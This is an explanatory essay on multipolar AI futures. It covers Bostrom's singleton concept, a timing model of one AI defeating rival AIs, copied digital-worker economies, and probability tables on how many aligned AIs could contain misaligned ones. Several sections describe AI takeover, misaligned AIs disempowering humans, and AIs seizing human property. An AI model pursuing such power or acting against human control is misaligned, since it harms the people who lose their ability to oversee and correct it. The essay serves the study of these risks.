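# Why a future with many powerful AIs could turn out very well or very badly

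## What it means to call a future with many AIs high-variance

In writing on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence, a multipolar outcome is a future in which several independent agents hold power and none can overrule the rest. The agents might be AI systems, or states and companies that act through AI systems. In a unipolar outcome, one agent holds decisive power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written on this contrast since the 1990s. Some readers have drawn from his work the idea that a world with many powerful AIs could end in very different ways. The agents might cooperate and prosper, with humans sharing in the prosperity. They might also go to war, or compete so harshly that hardly anyone, human or machine, lives well.

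"High variance" is a short name for that idea. *Superintelligence 17* (Grace, 2015) summarised part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for an online reading group. In a comment below the summary, one reader credited Bostrom with the point that multipolar scenarios are likely to be "extremely high variance", either very good or very bad. Bostrom's published arguments partly support this brief paraphrase, but we need to define several of its terms to see which part they support.

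### One agency at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations has neither power. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

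Many arrangements would still qualify. Bostrom named a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that nothing else could thwart. He also included a moral code that enforces itself. If followers of a code treat one another better than they treat outsiders, and can tell who complies, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread until everyone follows it. That world would have no ruler, but Bostrom counted it as a singleton provided the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole of society.

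A singleton can also contain a huge variety of independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background rules and be almost invisible in daily life.

Whether there is a singleton is therefore a separate question from whether a small group holds all the power. Bostrom (2016) pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that one can oppose the capture of the future by a small group and still want a singleton. A world republic and a world dictatorship are both singletons, but many people's wishes count in the first and few people's in the second. Without a singleton, power might lie with two hundred elected governments or with five rival juntas. The distinction matters in practice because some policies affect both. Bostrom expected that publishing AI research and code openly would make both capture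 by a small group and a singleton less likely, so anyone who fears the first and hopes for the second faces a trade-off.

The 2016 paper also describes a singleton more loosely, as a regime that has solved the major global problems of coordination and bargaining. Using that as the definition would settle much of the argument in advance, because every future in which many AIs cooperated on the large questions would count as a singleton, and only the failures would count as multipolar. The 2005 wording is safer because agents that cooperated for their own reasons would not count as a singleton if no body above them had either of the two powers. A self-enforcing code and a treaty among AI powers would both be close to the borderline. Whether the treaty created a singleton would depend largely on whether it could stop a member from breaking away.

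### A lead large enough to win

In this literature, a singleton usually develops from a unipolar outcome, which usually comes about when one agent gains a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence* defines this as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a more specific test, requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. In that paper, a multipolar world arises when the agents stall before any of them gains such an advantage, for example because states have agreed to a treaty. A singleton could still form later if the balance of power shifted.

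How big a lead is enough? The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, reduced the question to three lengths of time. Two AIs seek power, and one begins its development earlier. Let *L* be the second AI's lag, *A* the time the first needs to plan and carry out an attack once it is capable of one, and *D* the time the second needs to put up a defence. The first AI ends up alone if

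*A* < *L* + *D*.

If the attack takes 20 days, the lag is 15 and the defence takes 10, the defence is ready on day 25, five days too late. If the attack takes 30 days instead, the second AI survives and the world is multipolar. The time each AI takes to become capable doesn't affect the outcome, because it is the same for both in the model.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also showed how to turn guesses about these quantities into a probability. In their example, someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take days, should put the chance that one AI prevails at 92 per cent or more. This figure depends on the guesses fed into the model and is not evidence about real AIs. The model also assumes that the first AI attacks as soon as it can, that an attack on an undefended rival always succeeds, and that the two cannot bargain their way out of the conflict. It is useful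 for showing how sharp the threshold could be, because within the model a few days either way determine whether one AI survives or two.

Whether the surviving AIs are aligned is a separate question. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its designers or humanity intend, and misaligned otherwise. Designers and humanity may intend different things, so Bostrom's 2016 paper separates two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. Solving only the control problem would be disastrous if the AI served a tyrant.

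We can't answer either question by counting the AIs. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) identified the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans as the central danger, and noted that many misaligned systems of similar strength could cause it just as a single one could. They might compete fiercely with one another and still leave humans without power.

### The same average, a different spread

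Variance measures how widely possible outcomes scatter. It is the average of their squared distances from the mean, weighted by probability. On a scale where 0 is the worst future and 100 the best, a fair coin flip between 40 and 60 has the same mean, 50, as one between 0 and 100. The first has a variance of 100, since each outcome lies 10 from the mean, and the second has a variance of 2,500.

Calling a future high-variance leaves open whether it is better or worse than an alternative. Someone who cared only about the mean would be indifferent between the two coins, while someone who thought a civilisation could never recover from 0 would take the first. Higher variance is sometimes welcome. A financial option, for example, is the right to buy something later at a fixed price, and it gains value as the price becomes more volatile because the holder can decline to buy when the price is bad.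 The reader in Grace's group compared the case to such an option, then saw that the comparison fails because in a bad multipolar world probably nobody would have enough oversight left to decline.

"Either very good or very bad" is also a stronger claim than "high variance", because it means that most of the probability lies near the two ends of the scale, with little in between. A future equally likely to land anywhere from 0 to 100 has a variance of about 833, which is still large, but most of its outcomes are middling. This difference matters in a related debate about existential risk. Bostrom has suggested that people who weigh all generations equally should prioritise reducing existential risk above everything else. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects that priority, but accepts that it would be justified if the likely futures were all either extremely good or nearly worthless.

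Futures with a singleton also have a wide spread of possible outcomes, so spread alone doesn't distinguish multipolar futures from them. According to *Superintelligence*, what happens after a singleton forms depends almost entirely on its values, so the result could be very good or very bad. If an AI of unknown alignment controlled the whole world, the range of outcomes would be close to that of the coin that pays 0 or 100.

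A multipolar world, one with many powers, remains high-variance only if something links the outcomes in its different parts. Otherwise, having many powers could make the overall outcome less variable. Suppose the world is divided into a hundred regions, and a coin toss gives each region a score of either 0 or 100. If the tosses are independent, the variance of the world's average score is 25, compared with 2,500 if a single toss decided the score for the whole world. Some regions would go to ruin and others would flourish, but the average would probably be near 50. A weapon with which one region could ruin all the others would link their outcomes. So would a design flaw shared by all the AIs, which could make them fail together in a correlated failure. Bostrom discussed both possibilities in 2016.

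### Chance and ignorance

The word "variance" can also obscure the difference between two sources of uncertainty, chance and ignorance. A casino knows the exact odds of its roulette wheel but cannot predict where the ball will land, because the outcome depends on chance. Now suppose a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody has looked at it. Tossing it involves no chance, but an onlooker would still give even odds on heads because they don't know which coin it is.

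Chance within a process and ignorance about which process is operating both contribute to the variance, and their contributions add. Suppose a multipolar world runs by one of two processes that seem equally likely. Under the benign process, the outcome is 80 or 100, with equal chances. Under the destructive process, it is 0 or 20, also with equal chances. The variance within either process is 100. The two averages, 90 and 10, are each 40 from the overall mean of 50, which adds another 1,600. The total variance is 1,700, and ignorance about the process accounts for about 94 per cent of it. Someone who found out which process was operating would face a much narrower range of outcomes, either 80 to 100 or 0 to 20.

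Study can narrow the part of the spread that comes from ignorance, but narrowing the part that comes from chance requires changing the process that produces the outcomes, for example by guarding a dangerous technology better.

Most writers who call multipolar futures hard to foresee are describing how little we know about them. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard (2014) thought that competition among AIs serving different owners would be very hard to predict, so it would be hard to be confident that such AIs would help humans. He also described a way out, in which the AIs share their models of the world and negotiate a common set of goals, much as people sometimes do in politics. In the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the speaker says that people roughly know the task with a single AI, which is to solve alignment, but have almost no idea about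 a world of perhaps trillions of competing AIs. The companion piece *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes possibilities ranging from a fairly stable equilibrium among several AIs to a population that copies itself up to the limits of the available energy.

Uncertainty about how a process will end is weak evidence that its possible outcomes differ greatly, because people can also be uncertain when every possible outcome is tolerable. Calling a future with many AIs high-variance requires a further reason to think that both very good and very bad outcomes are realistic, and that reason has to come from the arguments for each extreme.

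### How Bostrom's view developed

The earliest version appears in an informal message to an online mailing list, in which Bostrom (1998) admitted he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. He was already clear that it could contain many independent minds. He wanted the idea to capture efficiency on a global scale, and contrasted this with the economist Robin Hanson's model of a race to colonise space, in which the competitors burn up resources that a coordinated civilisation would have kept. The idea left open what purpose this efficiency would serve.

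At the end of the message, Bostrom disagreed with another member of the list, who held that what happens after the singularity (the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change accelerates beyond human control) could take care of itself. Bostrom argued that, for all anyone knew, several paths were possible, and human choices beforehand might determine which one became real. This is an early form of the idea behind "high variance", though he was then applying it to the whole future and not especially to futures with many powers.

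Bostrom's 2005 essay presents the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he judged it "more likely true than not". His main historical evidence was the growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He thought better surveillance and reliable lie detection might speed the formation of a singleton, and a catastrophic war might build support for one. Stronger cryptography might hinder some types of singleton.

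The historical trend is weak support for the hypothesis, because units have grown larger but have never gone from a few to one. The hypothesis also doesn't specify when this would happen, so it could be true even if centuries of rivalry come first. Bostrom thought that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and he described both advantages and dangers.

In a chapter on multipolar outcomes, *Superintelligence* argues that we have more theory for predicting what many agents would do than for predicting what a singleton would do. For a singleton, Bostrom wrote, we can rely on little more than the laws of physics, the intermediate goals that almost any agent would find useful, and guesses about its final values. For many agents, we can also use game theory, economics and evolutionary theory to predict how they would interact. Multipolar worlds may therefore be more predictable in some ways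 and less in others, because the extra theory rules out some possibilities but the outcome depends on many more things than one agent's values. Bostrom expected the theory to identify salient possibilities but not to give a precise picture. He warned that the resulting society might be unattractive, and that it might not last because it could later coalesce into a singleton. Grace pointed out that the small space the book gives to multipolar outcomes probably doesn't reflect a wider consensus that a singleton is more likely or more important. Hanson has argued loudly for the opposite.

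By 2016 Bostrom was more pessimistic, listing a lower chance of a singleton as one effect of openness in AI research and adding that this "might be catastrophic". One reason was the offence-defence balance, the cost of attack compared with the cost of defence. Suppose it becomes cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, while protection stays prohibitively expensive. With many independent actors, someone will eventually release it by accident, for blackmail or in war.

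If each actor has a 1 per cent chance of releasing the microbe in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is (0.99)ⁿ for *n* actors. That is about 90 per cent for ten actors and about 37 per cent for a hundred. With enough actors or years, disaster becomes nearly certain, and the variance is then *low* because almost all the outcomes are bad. In Bostrom's argument, the variance stays high because we don't know whether any technology with such a lopsided balance exists to be found. His other main worry was an economy of digital workers that multiply until their welfare suffers, and he called the long-run equilibrium there difficult to predict as well.

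The paper gives fewer reasons to expect a very good result, but it does sketch one. In this scenario, many AIs pursue different goals, and none is strong enough to seize control alone or in a coalition. They compete for human customers and investors by offering favourable deals, as companies do. Bostrom doubted that this would last without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs and enforce the law. He also made a less attractive comparison, to seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the great powers and human populations as small principalities hoping they had allied with the winning side. Competition among powerful AIs need not protect humans, just as, he observed, the many rival humans of prehistory did little for the other hominid species.

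These are analogies, and neither comes with a probability, but they show how the same starting point could lead to either extreme, which unpredictability alone does not. In Bostrom's happier picture, a state able to enforce the law on every AI in the world would come close to meeting his 2005 definition of a singleton, in which case the multipolar future would turn out well because it had stopped being multipolar. The comparison with a singleton therefore depends on whether something less than that, such as a balance of strength or promises that the AIs can verify, could also produce a good outcome. For any particular world with many AIs, the question is why it ends well or badly when another that began the same way ends differently.

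## An economy of digital workers that can be copied

A digital worker is software that can do a person's job. It might be an AI system or a brain emulation, which is a computer model that reproduces the signals in a particular human brain closely enough to think as that person does. Its owner can make another by copying a file and renting a machine to run it on. In a chapter of *Superintelligence*, and again in 2016, Bostrom argued that many independent owners would keep making copies until the workers earned no more than they cost to run. This is called a Malthusian equilibrium, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that higher wages lead workers to raise more children, until the larger workforce pushes wages back down. Such an economy would be enormously productive, but it could still be either very good or very bad.

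### Why the owners would keep copying

Suppose a copy of a digital worker earns 10 dollars an hour and costs 2 dollars an hour in electricity and hardware. Its owner gains 8 dollars an hour, so many owners make copies. The new copies compete for the same jobs and spread into less valuable ones, so each additional copy earns a little less. Owners can profit from making more copies until a copy's earnings fall to 2 dollars an hour.

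Some invented numbers show how far this could go. Let *N* be the number of workers in millions, and suppose the last one added earns 100/√*N* dollars an hour. Copying stops when

100/√*N* = 2,

so √*N* is 50 and there are 2,500 million workers. Adding up what each worker contributed on joining gives the hourly output of the whole economy, which is 200√*N* million dollars.

| Workers (millions) | Pay per worker (dollars an hour) | Output (million dollars an hour) | Running costs (million dollars an hour) | Left over (million dollars an hour) |
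|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 2 | 198 |
| 625 | 4 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Going from one million workers to 2,500 million multiplies output by fifty and divides each worker's pay by fifty. The row for 625 million shows where a single owner of all the workers, who collects their pay, would stop, because each further copy would lower the pay of the owner's other workers by more than its own profit. With many owners, most of the fall in pay affects other owners' workers, so each owner ignores it and they keep adding copies until there are 2,500 million.

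A law could stop them sooner. If every owner in the world had to spend at least 4 dollars an hour on each worker, with the extra 2 dollars going on rest and pleasant surroundings, copying would again end at 625 million. But if only one country passed the law, owners elsewhere could offer the same work for less. Bostrom expected production to move quickly to wherever investors found the best terms, because software crosses borders more easily than people do and can provide most of its services from anywhere. The country would lose the work, and most digital workers would live as they would have without the law.

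Malthus's prediction has looked wrong for two hundred years because economies have grown faster than populations. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) attributes this to two limits on population growth. Most people don't want as many children as they could have, and children take about fifteen years to mature. A copied worker is an adult from the start, and its owner can make as many as the budget allows, so the population might double in days. Bostrom pointed out that a welfare programme would soon go bankrupt if it guaranteed every copy an income while copying was unlimited. Expanding into space would only delay the problem, since even at the speed of light the resources within reach grow roughly with the square of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially.

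### What the wage leaves open

Nobody could tell from a wage of 2 dollars an hour whether a digital worker's life was worth living. A pleasant simulated room need not cost more to run than a grim one. With 2.5 billion workers, a small difference in how an hour of work feels adds up to a vast amount of happiness or suffering, with no difference in output or pay.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives a detailed and fairly favourable account of such lives. It assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", arrive before AI software reaches human level, and applies standard economics and other sciences to the resulting world. Once owners can choose among scans of about a thousand people, pay in almost every job falls to within a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. Ems typically run at a thousand times human speed and work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. Most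 are short-lived copies that end or retire after a single task. Even so, Hanson argued, they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness or pain, and they could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Hanson thought this world did well by a utilitarian count of how many creatures find their lives worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier.

*Superintelligence 18*, a later instalment of the reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes Hanson conceding that people who studied the details and still wanted to disown such descendants might not be wrong.

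The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), thought it far too optimistic about how owners would treat their workers. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries almost never inflict pain, which suggests that pain is a poor motivator there. Caplan replied that those employees can quit. Where workers could not quit, as in Stalin's Soviet Union, bosses used pain and terror freely, and even the nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution.

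Hanson also argued that owning slaves brings little profit when wages barely cover a worker's upkeep. In the example, a worker who earns 2 dollars an hour and costs 2 dollars an hour to run leaves nothing for its owner. But low profits would not protect workers from cruelty. If harsh treatment raised a worker's output to 2.10 dollars an hour, harsh owners would undercut kind ones and take their business. If contented workers did better work, the same competition would drive harsh owners out. How digital workers are treated would therefore depend largely on which state of mind makes them most productive, and nobody knows which one does.

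Copying also makes it less likely that good and bad lives would balance out. In Hanson's forecast, most wages go to copies of about a thousand original people. A million copies of one mind in similar jobs would probably feel much the same about their work, so a mistake about how the original would feel would be repeated a million times. Such correlated outcomes keep the variance of a multipolar world high, even though the copies may belong to thousands of owners.

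It is just as uncertain who will own the surplus. Of the 10 billion dollars the economy produces each hour, half goes on running costs. The other 5 billion goes to whoever owns the things that workers need and that can't be copied, such as land or energy. The same number of workers on the same pay could lead to very different distributions of this surplus. Shared equally among eight billion people, it would give each of them about 5,500 dollars a year. If a thousand people owned everything, each would receive about 44 billion dollars a year and the rest of humanity would receive nothing.

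### What competition would reward

Hanson's ems stay recognisably human because he assumed that nobody can usefully rearrange something as complex and poorly understood as a brain. Bostrom's 2004 paper considers what might happen if people could. Emulated minds that could buy better arithmetic from a specialist module would no longer need their own. They might also come to outsource putting thoughts into words, and eventually deciding how to live. Minds that preferred to do these things themselves would lose ground to those that didn't. The result could be a rich and intricate society with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom worried that these particular machines would have no experiences, so all the wealth would benefit no one. He did not think machines in general matter less than biological humans.

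In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious but lose everything they enjoy for its own sake. Humans take pleasure in jokes, music and friendship because such tastes helped their ancestors, but an economy of copied workers might reward only drab, repetitive work. Bostrom doubted that these activities would survive as a way of showing off, as a peacock's tail advertises the bird's health. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which copied minds don't need. They could also prove their abilities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them. Much display is also worthless in itself, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America destroyed large amounts of their own wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

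When a reader of Caplan's review suggested editing out an em's self-awareness, Hanson replied that we know of no such part that could be removed from a brain while leaving the rest working. He thought ems were unlikely to lose any major human capacity, and more likely to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting. That is a good answer to the first of Bostrom's worries as it applies to ems, but it partly concedes the second. It also does little to reassure us about AI systems. Hanson expected AI software to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, but AI has come much further than brain emulation has. Engineers can redesign an AI far more freely than a scanned brain, and they may not know whether the AI was conscious to begin with.

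Bostrom saw no way to keep ruthlessly efficient minds from ever appearing, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He proposed using taxes and subsidies to change which minds are profitable to run. Suppose a worker with a rich inner life costs 3 dollars an hour to run, and a stripped-down one does the same work for 2. A tax of 1 dollar an hour on the stripped-down worker would remove its advantage. Bostrom preferred this approach to an outright ban because it would still allow stripped-down workers wherever they brought the greatest benefit.

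Bostrom doubted that private spending by people who value rich lives would be enough without a tax. More productive minds might steal from less productive ones, or lobby for laws that favoured themselves. Tastes might drift over the generations. And if a million people all want such lives to exist in the distant future, each can leave the others to pay for them. But the tax has the same problem as the welfare law, because a country that taxes its cheapest workers falls behind one that doesn't. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could make such a policy last.

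He argued against trusting evolution to keep producing better things because it has done so up to now, but he did not claim that the world is on course for either scenario. Even if life went extinct early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, the only observers would be on the remaining planets, looking back on a long record of success. Our own record is therefore weak evidence about what comes next.

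Competition could also erode alignment, even if every AI started out aligned, because an AI that spends part of its income on people has less left for making copies of itself. Suppose aligned AIs hold 99 per cent of all AI wealth and spend half their gains on humans, while the other 1 per cent belongs to AIs that reinvest everything. If the reinvestors' wealth doubles in each period, the aligned AIs' wealth grows by half, and the two groups are equal after 16 periods, when the reinvestors' wealth has grown about 65,000-fold. Aligned AIs might stay ahead much longer if they spent a smaller share on humans. If they spent only a tenth of their gains, the reinvestors would need about 90 doublings to catch up, and growth on that scale would almost certainly hit physical limits first.

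This calculation leaves out law, theft and changes of mind. Even if AIs with different values grew at the same rate, AIs that learn from one another could drift away from human values, since most random changes to a set of values would make it less like ours. Error-correcting codes can keep a copy identical to its original, but as Bostrom noted, they can't prevent changes that come from learning or adding new abilities. People might correct the drift when they build later AIs, if they still have the power to do so.

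### Futures that nobody chooses

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* treats the copied workers as one case of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Its main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmland fed more people than the same land did through hunting and gathering, so farmers outnumbered their neighbours and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably not have chosen the change, but no one in the Stone Age could choose for everybody.

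Assadi left open how good or bad an unchosen future would be. The fear is of "value erosion", in which competition permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could have achieved. Competition might lock in practices that stay profitable once technology stops changing. It might also change what the competitors want. An agreement to stop competing would then come too late, because those making it would already have different values.

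One objection is that many countries today restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and have lost little to competitors as a result. Assadi replied that this freedom may be temporary. Most countries now live well above subsistence and can tolerate some inefficiency, and technology changes so quickly that rivals have little time to displace uncompetitive institutions. Slower growth in income and technology would remove both protections. The example of the copied workers suggests that high incomes could disappear even while the economy was growing rapidly, if the population of workers grew faster still.

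According to Assadi, any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban the practices that competition rewards, many states could agree to give them up, or defence might be so much stronger than attack that each community could ignore its rivals. For example, a world government could impose the rule of 4 dollars an hour, states could adopt it by treaty, or one well-defended country could keep it and accept being poorer.

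Defence looks like the weakest of these protections. Strong borders would keep the well-treated workers safe, but other countries could go on copying workers until the well-treated ones were a tiny minority. Bostrom distinguished being wiped out by competitors from surviving with a shrinking share of the world. He would still have counted the second as a disaster, because of what the rest of the world's resources could have been used for.

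Assadi also showed how to turn beliefs about the three conditions into a minimum probability. Someone might put the chance of a world government at 30 per cent, the chance of strong coordination without one at 40 per cent, and the chance of a strong defensive advantage without either at 50 per cent. The chance that all three are missing is then

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing, its probability is at least 21 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, and Assadi recommended no particular figures. The certainty is also an assumption, although Assadi found it hard to see what else could stop the process. AI might help with the first two conditions, because a system that doesn't age and can be restored to an earlier state could enforce the same rules for a very long time.

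The argument is easiest to put into mathematics for space colonization. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who spread from star to star, with each star going to whoever arrives first. A colony grows for a while and then launches probes, some of which start new colonies at a distance *x* after a time *T*. Let *G* be the average number that succeed. If *G* is greater than 1 at the front of the wave, some colonists there can accept fewer successors in order to move faster, by leaving earlier or flying further. They pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until the front moves at the highest speed *x*/*T* for which *G* is still at least 1, where *G* is normally exactly 1. Each colony at the front then launches a great many probes, of which on average one succeeds. The colonists spend all the wealth of a star on keeping up, just as a copied worker spends its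 whole wage on keeping itself running.

The result depends on Hanson's assumption that nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, and on the race lasting long enough for selection to take effect. Patient colonists might avoid most of the waste. A civilisation that wanted to fill the universe with happy lives could race as hard as any other, with its probes carrying instructions to start creating those lives once no free stars remained within reach. If the instructions slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the probes would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race would end before such a small handicap mattered.

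That plan needs colonists whose goals stay the same for billions of years and who can defend what they settle. In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era. If they coordinate little, competition determines their character.

### What humans would live on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any human job better or more cheaply than a person. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argued that AGI could push human pay below what a person needs to stay alive. Barnett acknowledged that people have feared mass unemployment from machines for two centuries, and that wages have risen instead because automation created at least as many opportunities as it destroyed.

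In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson pointed out that traditional machines are so unlike people that machines can be better at many jobs and people at many others. But an em can do almost anything a human can, so if it is better at some jobs, it is probably better at nearly all of them, as cars are better than horses at nearly every kind of transport. In the example, a person doing the same work as a copied worker would earn 2 dollars an hour, which covers the copied worker's electricity and hardware but might not cover a person's food and rent.

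Humans would then have to live on property or transfers, and the sums could be large. Hanson expected the em economy to double about once a month, which would multiply it by 4,096 in a year. If the human share of all wealth fell to 1 per cent over that year, humans as a group would still end up about 41 times as rich. Caplan found such a growth rate incredible because zoning rules and shortages of key resources could slow growth at every stage. *What the Future Holds* records that both men nevertheless thought humans could go on living well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to keep running.

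Even if a group became 41 times richer on average, a member whose only asset was the ability to work would gain nothing. Hanson advised making sure that everyone has assets or insurance before the change begins, because it could take as little as five years once under way.

Governments could also redistribute the surplus. The worked example suggests they could do this more reliably by taxing land than by taxing each worker, because a tax on workers would drive the work abroad, while land can't move. A land tax would also leave the incentive to copy workers unchanged, since the last worker added produces no surplus to tax. The revenue would depend on how much of the surplus went to land rather than to things that can cross a border, such as patents.

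Owning property would only help humans if ems respected their ownership. Hanson hoped ems would treat humans as people now treat the retired. We don't kill retired people for their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on, and ems might depend on the same system. Caplan objected that ems live so fast that many generations would pass in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he reckoned, the chance over that year would be around 40 per cent.

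That figure requires about a hundred generations of ems in a year. At Hanson's typical speed, a human year contains a thousand em years, or forty generations of 25 years each, and the chance is about 18 per cent. Over the two years Hanson expected the em era to last, it would be about 33 per cent. Even these lower figures are alarming, though they assume that the danger is equally great in every generation. Caplan didn't expect any danger, because he thought owners would copy only the most docile people they could find, who would never rebel. Workers that docile would also struggle to object if their owners mistreated them.

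A powerful AI might leave humans their property for selfish reasons. If it expects to collect from them for years, it does better to take only a part, as a sensible autocrat does, because taking everything now would leave less to take later. An AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future would lack this reason to hold back, but people could refuse to produce more than they needed for themselves until it paid in advance. If it was patient enough to wait for the goods, it would do better to pay. But both arguments assume that humans still make something the AI wants. In a fully Malthusian economy they might not, because a copied worker could make the same things for 2 dollars an hour.

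## Ten AIs, some of them unsafe

Humans who made nothing useful to a misaligned AI could still be safe if other AIs protected them. This hope is a common reason for preferring many AIs to one. Designers may fail to align some AIs, but the aligned ones could restrain the rest, much as a mostly law-abiding society copes with its criminals. Whether that would work depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to contain the others, which depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence.

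### How many aligned AIs are enough

Suppose ten AIs are equally powerful, and each is aligned with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A world run by just one such AI would be safe 90 per cent of the time. If a single misaligned AI can cause a disaster, a world with ten is safe only when all ten are aligned, and the probability of that is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

But if six aligned AIs can contain the other four, the world with ten AIs is safe 99.8 per cent of the time. The only difference between the two cases is how many of the AIs must be aligned for the world to be safe.

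To work out the other cases, let *p* be the probability that each AI is aligned. The chance that exactly *i* of the ten are aligned is C(10, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ⁱ, where C(10, *i*) is the number of ways of choosing *i* AIs from ten. The probability that the world is safe is the sum of these chances for every *i* from the number of aligned AIs needed for safety up to ten.

| Aligned AIs needed for safety | Chance of safety if *p* = 0.9 | Chance of safety if *p* = 0.1 |
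|---|---|---|
| All ten | 35% | almost 0% |
| At least eight | 93% | almost 0% |
| At least six | 99.8% | 0.015% |
| At least two | almost 100% | 26% |
| At least one | almost 100% | 65% |
| (One AI on its own) | 90% | 10% |

When *p* is 0.9, ten AIs are safer than one if the world can survive two misaligned ones. If it can survive only one, the chance of safety is 74 per cent, so a single AI would be safer. When *p* is 0.1, ten AIs are safer than one if two aligned AIs can protect everybody, but if three are needed, the chance of safety drops to 7 per cent. In both cases, the tipping point is close to the expected number of aligned AIs, which is nine in the first case and one in the second.

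With more AIs, luck matters less. If there are a hundred and *p* is 0.9, the chance that all are aligned is about 0.003 per cent, while it is practically certain that a majority are. Anyone who knew the threshold could predict the outcome with confidence. Someone who gave even odds to "all must be aligned" and "a majority is enough" would put the chance of safety at about one half, and almost all of that uncertainty would come from not knowing the threshold.

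### The argument for having many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively concluded that a world with many AIs is likely to be safer for humans. They imagined that only a tenth of new AIs turn out aligned. If one AI defeats all its rivals, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be aligned, and these could advocate for humanity.

That conclusion depends on how much a small minority of aligned AIs could do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein did not put a number on the "critical mass" of aligned AIs. With a thousand AIs, a tenth of them aligned on average, humans would almost certainly be safe if the critical mass were 5 per cent and almost certainly doomed if it were 20 per cent.

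They think a minority might be enough because, in international relations, small states gain influence by joining coalitions. Suppose nine misaligned AIs form two rival blocs, one of five and one of four. A single aligned AI could make the blocs equal by joining the smaller one, and it might ask that bloc to leave humans alone in return. It would lose this leverage if the nine settled their differences. An AI can be misaligned in many ways, so the nine might have little in common, but they could still agree that humans are using land and energy the AIs want for themselves.

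Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recognised that humans could become "civilian casualties" of a long war between AIs, even with many aligned AIs on their side. They accepted that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI.

Having several AIs could also give people more than one attempt at alignment. If the first powerful AI will take over the world, its designers have to get its values right on the first try, which engineers seldom manage with anything new. A researcher in 2015 could hardly have worked out how to align today's language models, because almost nobody foresaw what they would be like. The current methods came from trial and error on weaker models. If no AI can take over, the designers of the second and third can learn from what went wrong with the first.

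Suppose the first attempt to build an aligned AI has a 50 per cent chance of success, and people learn enough from each failure to halve the chance that the next attempt fails. If they survive the failures and can replace the faulty AIs, they have a 98 per cent chance of building an aligned AI within three attempts. That chance falls to 71 per cent if each failure has an even chance of being fatal, and to 50 per cent, the same as with a single attempt, if the first failure is always fatal. Repeated attempts are therefore most useful where a misaligned AI can do only limited damage.

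### Where attack is cheap

If each of ten AIs could make the cheap but devastating microbe in Bostrom's 2016 example, safety would require all ten to be aligned. Nine aligned AIs could do little once the tenth had released the microbe. They would have to discover the tenth AI's plan and stop it before the release, so their ability to monitor that AI would matter more than their numbers.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) generalises this example. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one, and that continued technological development will therefore eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely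 likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition".

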